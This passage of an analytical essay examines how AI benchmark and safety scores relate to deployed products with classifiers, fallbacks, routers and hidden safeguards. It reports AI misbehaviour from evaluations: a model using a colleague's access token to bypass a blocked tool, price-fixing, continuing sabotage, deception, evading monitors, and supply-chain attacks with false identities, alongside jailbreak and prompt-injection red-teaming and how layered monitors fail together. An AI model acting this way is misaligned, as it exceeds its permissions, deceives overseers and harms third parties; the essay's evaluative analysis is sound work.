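The mistake of taking Mythos 5's scores for Fable 5's probably began with Anthropic's launch table. According to The Decoder's caption, asterisks marked the benchmarks on which Fable 5 scored slightly lower because of fallbacks, and a reader who misses them will take the listed scores as Fable 5's. R&D World (2026) avoided this by giving each configuration its own column.

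An error of 0.3 points is harmless, but the same mistake would add 3.7 points to Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench. On ExploitBench, it would make the public product appear to have abilities that its safeguards are meant to block.

Scores also move in the other direction. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), another article in The Batch, acknowledged that Mythos 5 had no independent evaluations, so it described the model's performance by citing Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have matching capabilities, and Artificial Analysis' rankings of Fable 5. Those rankings included answers from Opus 4.8. If anything, this probably understates Mythos 5, but it applies an independent score to a configuration that the rankings had not tested.

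Even a careful reader of the system card can mistake which configuration a score belongs to. The main summary table has a column for each configuration, but many benchmarks have a score in only one. Most of the mathematics and science scores are for Mythos 5, while the scores from several tests run by outside companies, such as the coding benchmark FrontierCode, are for Fable 5. Anthropic uses the joint name "Fable/Mythos 5" in its finance tests. On OfficeQA, which tests work with old US Treasury documents, it reports a score for "Claude Mythos 5" that it measured with the safety classifiers on.

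Scores on OfficeQA Pro, the harder version of that test, are a poor measure of how much the safeguards lower performance, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 received the documents in different formats. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 extracted text, and it scored 67.1%. The software company Databricks gave Fable 5 images of the pages, and it scored 57.9%. Opus 4.8, tested both ways, fell from 66.2% with text to 48.1% with images. The 9-point difference between the two Claude 5 models therefore comes largely or entirely from the test set-up.

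### What a leaderboard label should include

Artificial Analysis includes the fallback model in the entry's name. It lists the original release as "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)", where "Max" is the reasoning effort, so readers can see that the score belongs to a combination of two models. The label does not show how often Opus 4.8 answered, but Artificial Analysis gave that figure in its launch article.

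The labels for Fable 5.1 are less specific, such as "Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback)", with one entry for each of five effort levels. "Default" means that Anthropic's rules choose whether the fallback is Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Many customers get the same setup, but Anthropic can change those rules without renaming the model, and the label would stay the same. Artificial Analysis reported that fallbacks produced about 4% of the output tokens in its September test. This figure can't be compared with the 8% of tasks that used a fallback for Fable 5, because a task with a fallback may contain many tokens from the first model.

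The effort level can matter more than the fallback. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 66 at maximum effort, where it used 11 times as many output tokens. A person who sees the score of 66 and then uses the product at low effort is getting performance closer to 58.

The date of a score also matters, because guardrails change. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 after its launch and brought it back with the cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless debugging requests. Mercor, a company that runs its own benchmarks, reported in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the returning product scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points less than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve finding a fault from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score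 fell only 2 points on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software, and the score on a separate test of professional office work hardly changed.

Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier but gives no fallback counts. The pattern fits that explanation, because a request to examine a server's logs for a fault resembles a request to examine them for a weakness. The shop owner's question falls into the category that got worse, and the owner could not have learned of the drop from the product's name.

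A label can be even more misleading when the tested model isn't in the product at all. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. That score, which ranked second, came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation that Meta didn't release. After complaints, LMArena added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first entry was a customised model.

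Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, so a careful reader could have known about it, but the ranking itself showed a familiar name in second place. No customer could use the weights that scored 1417, whereas Mythos 5's scores at least come from the weights that answer most of Fable 5's requests.

GPT-5 raised a related problem four months later. OpenAI's API offered the reasoning model as "gpt-5", with four effort settings from minimal to high, and the fast chat model under a separate name, but it didn't offer ChatGPT's router. A leaderboard entry called "GPT-5" could therefore refer to the reasoning model at any of the four settings or to the chat model, but not to the product that chose between them. LMArena eventually listed "gpt-5-high" and "gpt-5-chat" separately. Artificial Analysis listed each effort level separately, and minimal scored far below high.

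These labels were accurate, but few people used the configurations in the top entries. By Altman's figures, only 7% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day after the launch, and nothing suggests that those conversations ran at high effort. To score ChatGPT itself, a tester would have needed to know what share of each kind of question the router sent to each model, which OpenAI didn't publish. People disagreed over whether GPT-5 was a great advance or a disappointment partly because some had read scores for one model while others had mostly used another.

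Some leaderboards now list the product in which a model was tested. Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra twice on MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. The gap is only eight tasks, so its size is uncertain, but a buyer choosing between the two products would want both scores.

### Which score to quote

The bare model's score is the right one for judging what could happen if the safeguards failed. Someone who stole the weights or got past every classifier would get Mythos 5, which is why Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests with safeguards off. The bare model's score is also the right one for measuring progress in training, because Fable 5's score can rise when Anthropic loosens a classifier, even if the model hasn't improved.

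The bare model's score is also relevant to vetted customers who can use Mythos 5, but only in the subjects for which they have approval. At launch, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards off and its cyber safeguards on. Neither column in the system card describes that whole configuration. A laboratory with this access could rely on Mythos 5's biology results, such as its 46.1% on the hardest problems in BioMysteryBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 40.0%. For the laboratory's programming work, Fable 5's 84.3% on Terminal-Bench would be a better guide.

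For everybody else, the product's score is the right one to quote. It should include the second model's answers for a subscriber to the Claude app, but count refusals as failures for a developer who hasn't turned on fallbacks in the API. For that developer, 55.56% on GPQA Diamond was the realistic score in June, though it may understate the model's ability. That score is out of date now that Anthropic has narrowed the biology safeguards.

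*Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes further and argues that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, because a score without classifiers describes something the public can't use and a score with them describes a system that keeps changing. Mercor's results support the second point well. But "impossible" is too strong for much ordinary work. On SWE-bench Pro the two configurations differed by 0.3 points, so outsiders testing Fable 5 could measure the underlying model almost as well as Anthropic could. In biology and security the article is right, and outsiders without special access have to rely on Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.

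Buyers can use the formula for lost points to roughly estimate their own loss. If 2% of a team's coding tasks fall back and each fallback loses 17.7 points, as on Terminal-Bench, the team scores about a third of a point below Mythos 5. If half of its tasks fall back, it scores about 9 points below. The penalty will vary with the kind of work, but the team can easily measure its fallback rate by running a few hundred of its own tasks through the API and counting how many responses name an Opus model.

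## Which safety findings describe the model, and which describe the product?

"This assistant is safe" can mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that it rarely does harm unprompted, or that its guardrails stop people who want to misuse it. One of these can be true while the others are false. A model might be able to break into a shop owner's server, never do so unasked, and still help a thief who words the request cleverly.

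### Can it, would it, and would anything stop it?

Each claim needs its own kind of test:

| Claim | Best evidence | What goes wrong with other tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Safeguards off, ideally with a version that doesn't refuse | A blocked request looks like a lack of ability |
| What the model tends to do | The model with its normal training, then the product if prompts or guardrails could change the behavior | A version that doesn't refuse may behave worse than the released one |
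| How well the guardrails stop misuse | Safeguards on, against people who try hard to get past them | A test of the bare model leaves the guardrails out |

Developers often measure dangerous abilities with a *helpful-only* model, a variant without the usual training to refuse. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5's reasoning model in both forms. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biology tasks, while the helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on designing DNA fragments. Someone who saw only the refusals could have concluded that the model knew very little.

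Helpful-only scores aren't exact either, and may understate what the released model knows. On SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, the ordinary model scored 53.7% and the helpful-only one 42.9%. The two versions dated from different weeks in July 2025, so the gap may have several causes.

A helpful-only model is the wrong one to test for tendencies. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively in about 4% of its test runs and the helpful-only variant in 28%. Apollo designed the tests to provoke deception, so neither figure predicts how often the models would deceive in ordinary use. The 28% is also not GPT-5's rate, because it comes from a variant that no customer could use.

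A test of guardrails has to use tasks that the model could do without them, or a failure may come from lack of skill. Anthropic therefore chose hacking tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. Its automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation after a block. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. This is good evidence about Fable 5's defences. The underlying model is not bad at hacking, and the low completion rate is not evidence that it is.

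### What Anthropic tested on which configuration

In biology, Anthropic ran its expert attacks and its trials of how much the model helps people on an early helpful-only version. It did not directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, but expected similar dangerous capabilities. It used the final Mythos 5 for an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. A Fable 5 subscriber could not have repeated the exercise at launch because the product blocked almost all biology, but it was still the right exercise for judging what a malicious person could do with the model's weights.

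Anthropic tested both configurations on ordinary harmful requests, in seven languages and on 16 subjects. Mythos 5 gave a harmless reply 97.09% of the time. Fable 5, with its classifiers and model switching active, did so 96.94% of the time through the API without a system prompt and 98.51% with the prompt from the Claude app. On this test, the prompt made a measurable difference but the classifiers did not. Fable 5's new classifiers cover only a few subjects, such as hacking and biology, which helps explain this result. Fable 5 also refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects slightly more often with the prompt (0.49%) than without it (0.01%).

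Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for deception, sabotage and reckless behavior, mostly describes the bare model. Anthropic says it focused on Mythos 5 "rather than specific product surfaces", and that most of this testing therefore gives no results for Fable 5. The central part was an automated audit, with about 2,900 investigations per model, in which one AI model invented situations and tested how another behaved.

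In one investigation, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the tool it needed was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, noted in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. Fable 5 would very probably do the same, because nothing in such a job involves biology or an attack on software, so it wouldn't trigger the classifiers.

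When the guardrails don't trigger, a finding about the model is also a finding about the product, at least if the prompt and tools are similar. Results from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, support this. Fable 5 never fell back to Opus 4.8 while running a simulated vending-machine business, so the results also apply to Mythos 5's weights. When Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price-fixing.

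### The audit with the safeguards on

Where the guardrails do step in, testers have to evaluate the whole system. Anthropic did this in what it calls a "lightweight" audit, in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 tried to get harmful help from Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 (another Claude model), each behind its normal misuse classifiers. It ran about 440 investigations per target, each limited to 50 actions, using only misuse scenarios. Over half of Fable 5's transcripts included a fallback. Overall, Fable 5 was less open to misuse than Opus 4.8.

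That result is slightly odd. In the main audit, Mythos 5 on its own was about as open to misuse as Opus 4.8, which took over in more than half of Fable 5's transcripts. Switching between two such models shouldn't by itself make the product much safer. The improvement may come from the interruptions, since a block can disrupt an attacker's gradual work towards a harmful request and uses up some of the 50 actions. Or Mythos 5 may behave better than Opus 4.8 in the conversations that the classifiers don't interrupt. Anthropic doesn't separate these explanations. If the action limit explains much of the improvement, a patient attacker would do better than the audit suggests.

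The audit also reproduced only one way of using Fable 5, because Anthropic let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests, as it does in the Claude apps. A developer who leaves this fallback off would get refusals instead, which should mean less misuse but also less help. Because the scenarios were all about misuse, the audit can't show how often Fable 5 lies to its users or deletes their files.

Skilled people got further than you might expect from the 440 investigations. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole task. Outside participants in a private competition made 2,000 attempts against Fable 5, and all failed, but they couldn't use the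 API to automate attacks or rewind after a block. AISI called its results interim and warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by how long its testers took.

### A mixture of two models' habits

Anthropic described Fable 5's tendencies as a mixture when assessing two dangers, that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside governments. It had already assessed Opus 4.8 for both, so it only had to check what Mythos 5 would add.

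A product that chooses between two models based on the request can misbehave more often than either model does overall, or less often. If the choice had nothing to do with when the models misbehave, the product's rate would lie between theirs. Suppose half of all requests are about finance and half about medicine. One model misbehaves in 4% of finance requests and never in medicine, and the other misbehaves in 4% of medical requests and never in finance, so each misbehaves in 2% of requests overall. A product that sends finance to the first model and medicine to the second misbehaves in 4% of requests, and one that does the reverse never misbehaves.

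Nothing suggests that Fable 5 resembles the bad case. But its classifiers route to Opus 4.8 because of Mythos 5's capabilities in biology and security, so the routing doesn't show which model behaves better in those areas. Anthropic's small audit shows this for misuse but not for sabotage, which the mixture remark was about.

Treating a product as a mixture also assumes that one model produces each answer, but a fallback may hand a half-finished job to another model. The closest evidence is another AISI test, in which models had to continue a task whose earlier steps had already sabotaged safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, and Opus 4.8 only 1%. This suggests that switching to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task is fairly safe and that switching back to Fable 5 is riskier. It is only weak evidence, because AISI wrote the sabotage into the transcripts itself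 and wasn't studying fallbacks.

### A safety fix that stays in the app

The clearest difference between a model and a product in the system card has nothing to do with classifiers. Anthropic simulated long conversations with users who talked about suicide or self-harm, and counted the share in which the model responded appropriately throughout:

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
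| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

Mythos 5 scored 54% and the earlier Mythos Preview 70%, both without a system prompt. Fable 5's margins of error suggest that Anthropic scored only about 50 conversations in each setting, but a 38-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the three models also reverses, with Fable 5 scoring lowest in the API and highest in the app, although the differences between models are within or close to the margins of error.

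The problem appears only in long conversations. In single-message tests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly more than 99% of the time in both settings. Over several turns, Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to suggest substitutes for self-harm, a practice clinicians dispute, and to give users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned. It also sometimes endorsed self-harm as an effective way to cope, or agreed with a user's reasons for avoiding professional help.

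Before the launch, Anthropic rewrote the Claude app's system prompt to address these faults. The new prompt made the substitutes and the diagnoses less common, and partly corrected the replies that supported avoiding help. It worked less well on replies that treated self-harm as a way to cope, and Anthropic may have to correct those in training.

A developer who builds a companion or tutoring app on Fable 5 doesn't get these safeguards automatically, because Anthropic doesn't apply its own app's prompt to the API. Without that prompt, Fable 5 scored about the same as the bare Mythos 5, so its classifiers don't replace it. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. They could start from Anthropic's published prompt, but they would have to know that the problem exists, test the prompt in their own product and keep it up to date. For example, Anthropic's prompt includes a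 working helpline for people with eating disorders, but without the prompt the model may still recommend one that has closed.

A developer can't assume that Anthropic's prompt improves every model's safety score. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5's score rose from 88% without the prompt to 96% with it, but Sonnet 4.6's fell from 92% to 85%.

A school that wants to know whether "Fable 5" is safe for students in distress can't rely on either column unless it uses the Claude app, which is for adults only, or the API with no system prompt. For any other product, the supplier would have to rerun the long conversations on that product.

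### GPT-5's models and the router between them

OpenAI described GPT-5 at its launch as a unified system, but tested its parts separately. Most results in the system card are for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model, and gpt-5-main, the fast one, with the smaller models in an appendix. The card mentions the router only in the introduction. OpenAI reported no test of how the router chose between the models, or of whether it sent risky conversations to the safer one.

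On known jailbreaks that asked for help with non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main, the fast model, 6.6%. ChatGPT's rate depended on the share of these prompts that reached each model. If the router sent a random 10% of them to the fast model, ChatGPT would have given an unsafe answer about 1.1% of the time, and if it sent 90%, about 6%. An attacker might also have worded a request to look simple enough for the fast model.

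The router could also affect which checks a request went through. The card describes biology monitors that covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, because OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as potentially dangerous in that field. It doesn't describe the same monitors for gpt-5-main, which may have been sensible, since that model was less capable.

OpenAI did test the whole product in other ways. Outside testers attacked the safeguards within ChatGPT, and two groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or emails and meant to take control of the assistant. These groups targeted ChatGPT's connections to other services rather than the model alone. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before the release. OpenAI also measured flattery by gpt-5-main in real ChatGPT traffic and found it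 was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

Results from a router test would have gone out of date sooner, because OpenAI kept retraining the router on users' behavior and began testing safety routing the following month. But OpenAI could have run the jailbreak prompts through ChatGPT's automatic setting and reported how many prompts each model answered and how many got an unsafe reply.

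### A break-in with the safeguards off

One safety test of an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, deliberately covered the model alone. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, whose security design experts had reviewed. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

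AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use. The simulation also had no security team to respond, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the test doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

The result still matters. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. That advice makes sense for a company that has to plan for attackers who get past a provider's guardrails, or who use a similar model without any. AISI's test shows only the upper end of the danger to a customer who wants to know what ChatGPT will help a stranger do.

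The model also provides some of the protection, through its training to refuse. OpenAI calls this the "model layer" of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. With Astra, the other layers have to catch the remaining 8.5%, and it is harder than it looks to work out how many of those requests they let through.

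### Why two layers can fail together

Suppose that a product has two checks and each misses 5% of harmful requests. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.25% get through. The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

The second factor is the chance that check B misses a request that check A has already missed. If the checks fail independently, this chance is still 5%, and 0.25% of requests get through both. If both checks miss the same requests, the chance is 100%, and 5% get through, the same as with check A alone. If the chance is 30%, 1.5% get through, six times the figure for independent checks.

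The checks' failures are likely to overlap. A company may train both checks on examples from the same rules, which would give them the same gaps. An attacker can divide a dangerous task into pieces that look harmless to any check. Attackers also keep whatever worked against one layer and change it until it works against the next. Even if each attempt had only a 0.25% chance of success, somebody who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

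The arrangement of the layers matters too. In GPT-5's biology safeguards, the reasoning monitor checked only the conversations that a topic filter passed to it, so both layers had to work for the system to block a harmful answer.

OpenAI published figures for each part. On the hardest prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time. The filter missed 4% of biology conversations, and the monitor missed 16.2% of a set of difficult cases. At these rates, the model would answer 790 of 10,000 hard prompts unsafely. The filter would send about 758 of those to the monitor, which would catch about 636. About 154 would reach the user, including the 32 the filter missed. Multiplying all three miss rates would give only 5, which is too low even if the filter and monitor fail independently, because the monitor checks only what the filter sends it. The 154 isn't a real-world estimate, because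 OpenAI measured the rates on different sets of unusually difficult material.

The attacks on GPT-5 show both the value and the limits of extra guardrail layers. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and reported 277 jailbreaks of the model. OpenAI reviewed 60 of them and found that its monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading errors. The monitor therefore rarely, if ever, failed against attacks aimed at the model.

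Testers who attacked the whole system did better. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found a possible route past the monitors, but using it made the answers much worse. AISI found several jailbreaks that the monitor would have caught and one that got past every layer, which OpenAI then began fixing. AISI had seen details of the safeguards that ordinary attackers don't have. OpenAI also says that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. Bans are useful because they limit how many attempts an attacker gets.

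### Is safety a property of the model at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that developers and regulators wrongly treat safety as a property of the model. Their best-known example is a phishing email. A model asked to write a persuasive message has no way to determine whether the user works in marketing or plans to steal passwords, because the harmful part may be a link the user adds later. They compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the filters email services already run.

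Much of the evidence from Fable 5 supports this argument. The same weights are used in a product that blocks exploit-writing for the public and in one that permits it for approved defenders. Changing the prompt moved the self-harm score by 38 points. The argument also applies to some of the guardrails, though its supporters don't always notice this. A classifier that reads only the conversation has no more information than the model about why somebody wants a list of security holes. Trusted access programmes add some of the missing context by checking who the user is.

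But the argument works best for misuse of a service that a company runs and monitors. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the classifiers, account bans and system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

The same is true when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then run the model without the developer's guardrails. Developers can try to make such models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked for open models of proteins, but that further training by somebody else might undo it. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that other defences remain, such as checks by the companies that make DNA to order, but how strong those checks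 need to be depends on what the model can do, which is a property of its weights.

A company's own staff use a model before any customer does, often with fewer restrictions. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities, pointed this out after testing gpt-5-thinking. It found no serious danger of the kinds it looked for. If it had, the best time to act would already have passed, because internal use and theft of the weights were possible before METR got access. Safeguards built for the public product would come too late to protect against risks from internal use. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, according to OpenAI's safety overview.

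Approved users of Mythos 5 are in a similar position. Vetting reduces the danger that they will misuse the model, but it doesn't make the model more careful when it works on their systems. For them, the alignment assessment of the bare model is the most relevant part of Anthropic's system card.

The most serious objection to the essay's title concerns harm that no user asked for. In 2026, AI agents under test at AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar behaviour in simulations that involved no real systems, where the model created false identities and put malicious code into open-source projects.

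Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that the incident did not show how such models behave in production. The testers had switched off the safety filters, and the agent had turned to deception while trying to solve a hard security problem. He has a point about that task, because Fable 5's cyber classifiers flag nearly all openly offensive work and would probably have stopped the job early.

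However, they would have stopped it because of its subject, not because the agent had exceeded its instructions. The model that borrowed a colleague's access token was doing routine programming. A misuse classifier is designed to detect users with bad aims, and the user in that case had none.

A provider can also add a guardrail that checks for this, such as OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra. OpenAI calls the model's own alignment "the primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. Test results support this view. When told to try, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, and it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol when nobody tells it to. This finding describes the model's own behavior, which the product's safety depends on.

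## Can users and outside researchers tell what produced an answer?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with one safeguard designed so that users wouldn't notice it. If a request seemed to concern frontier model development, such as designing AI chips or the software that trains large models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse. Users saw no notice and no switch to another model.

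Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. The company has since replaced the paragraph, but Willison (2026) quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The original paragraph listed three techniques. Prompt modification changes the text given to the model. A *steering vector* is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activations to change its behavior in a chosen way. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of weights, often ones added to the original weights. Only the third technique changes the weights, but a reply produced with any of them would still have been labeled Fable 5.

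Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A few customers could therefore be affected far more than the average suggests. If those organisations sent no more traffic than others, roughly 30% of their requests would have got weakened answers. They probably send much more, which would make that share smaller, but Anthropic didn't publish what share of their requests was affected.

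The company said it worried that Claude would speed up rivals who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

Goldman (2026) reported fierce criticism of the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. His objection applies whether the restriction is open or hidden, and Anthropic kept the restriction.

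Within two days, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic rewrote the description in the system card and recorded the change in a log dated June 11, but didn't name the three techniques in either place. It did write in the revised card that early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning, which is the only published hint of what the weakening could do. Anthropic says the launched version did not increase the model's apparent distress, but it hasn't said how much worse the answers were.

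### The case for secrecy

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Someone who sees every fallback can reword a request until the fallback stops, so a visible safeguard also has to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. When the safeguard is hidden, an attacker doesn't know which attempts failed. Anthropic said it could therefore make the hidden safeguard narrower, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

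The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted this reasoning but thought the decision was a serious mistake, because secrecy makes even unaffected people suspicious of any odd answer about machine learning. He argued that a visible fallback in 0.3% of cases would do less harm than a hidden intervention in 0.03% that left 3% of queries under suspicion.

The claim about false positives also has a weakness, because nobody could have reported a mistake by the hidden safeguard, and the only count of its errors would have been Anthropic's own. If the safeguard had mistakenly given a researcher a subtly faulty training script, the researcher might also have spent a week looking for the fault.

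Claude's constitution tells the model to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, but the safeguard made the product fall short without disclosing it. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a provider could use the same methods to change answers for one political party or one person, and that a government could press it to do so. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Forethought therefore wants companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, so that employees would have clear grounds for exposing a breach.

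Mowshowitz pointed out that every AI company already discourages some answers in ways users can't see, because it trains its models to avoid certain subjects. But this training applies to everybody, so a tester who asks the right questions can measure it. A company can also reasonably hide exactly where a classifier's threshold lies, or flag conversations for later review without telling the user, because neither changes the answer the user relies on. Deliberately weakening an answer while presenting it as the model's best effort is much harder to defend, even if it happens rarely.

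### Changes that nobody intended

Providers can also accidentally change what users get. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

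About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, according to a summary of Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The routing was also "sticky", so a user's next messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. One person could therefore repeatedly get poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the error began, and finished releasing the fix on September 18.

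Two other bugs made the cause harder to find. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Each affected different models and hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations. The effect on benchmark scores can also be too small to notice. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a benchmark run through the same routing can lose at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted answer is wrong, and ordinary variation between runs would easily hide a drop of that size. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve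 customers.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code got worse while the models behind it stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, so Claude worked without a record of why it was doing things. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that asked for shorter messages. Broader tests later showed that this line lowered one score by 3%.

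The API was unaffected, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 there during those weeks would have found nothing wrong. Even Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the fault, partly because two internal experiments interfered. Anthropic had announced in the product that the default effort was lower, but most users did not change the setting, and many felt that Claude had become less intelligent.

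### Labels, self-descriptions and speed

The easiest evidence to check is the model name that a product attaches to its reply. Claude's fallback notices and the matching API field show a model switch that the provider chooses to disclose. The model name wouldn't have revealed the hidden safeguard, the wrong servers or the lost reasoning.

The model name in a response is even less reliable when another company passes on the messages. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies relays, which resell access to other companies' models. A relay can change the reasoning effort set in a request before forwarding it, then change the model name and token count in the response.

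Asking an assistant what model it is works poorly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about their identity. The models usually gave only a family name and a developer. They correctly answered questions about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models often repeated this claim, though some occasionally contradicted it.

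Response speed can lead users to suspect, correctly, that the model has changed, as it did for the Codex subscriber who found the switch to GPT-5.2. But replies also slow down when servers are busy or a model thinks for longer, and a relay can add a delay to make a cheap model look like an expensive one. A recorded model name was better evidence in both the Codex case and the discovery of ChatGPT's safety routing.

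Classifiers can identify some models by their writing style. Cai and colleagues describe earlier research in which trained classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues tried the method on *quantized* models, which store their weights with less numerical precision to save money, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

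### How many trials a benchmark needs

Another option is to run a benchmark and see whether the score is too low. Suppose a seller promises a system that solves 88.0% of tasks but delivers one that solves 84.3%, the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the trials are independent, each system needs

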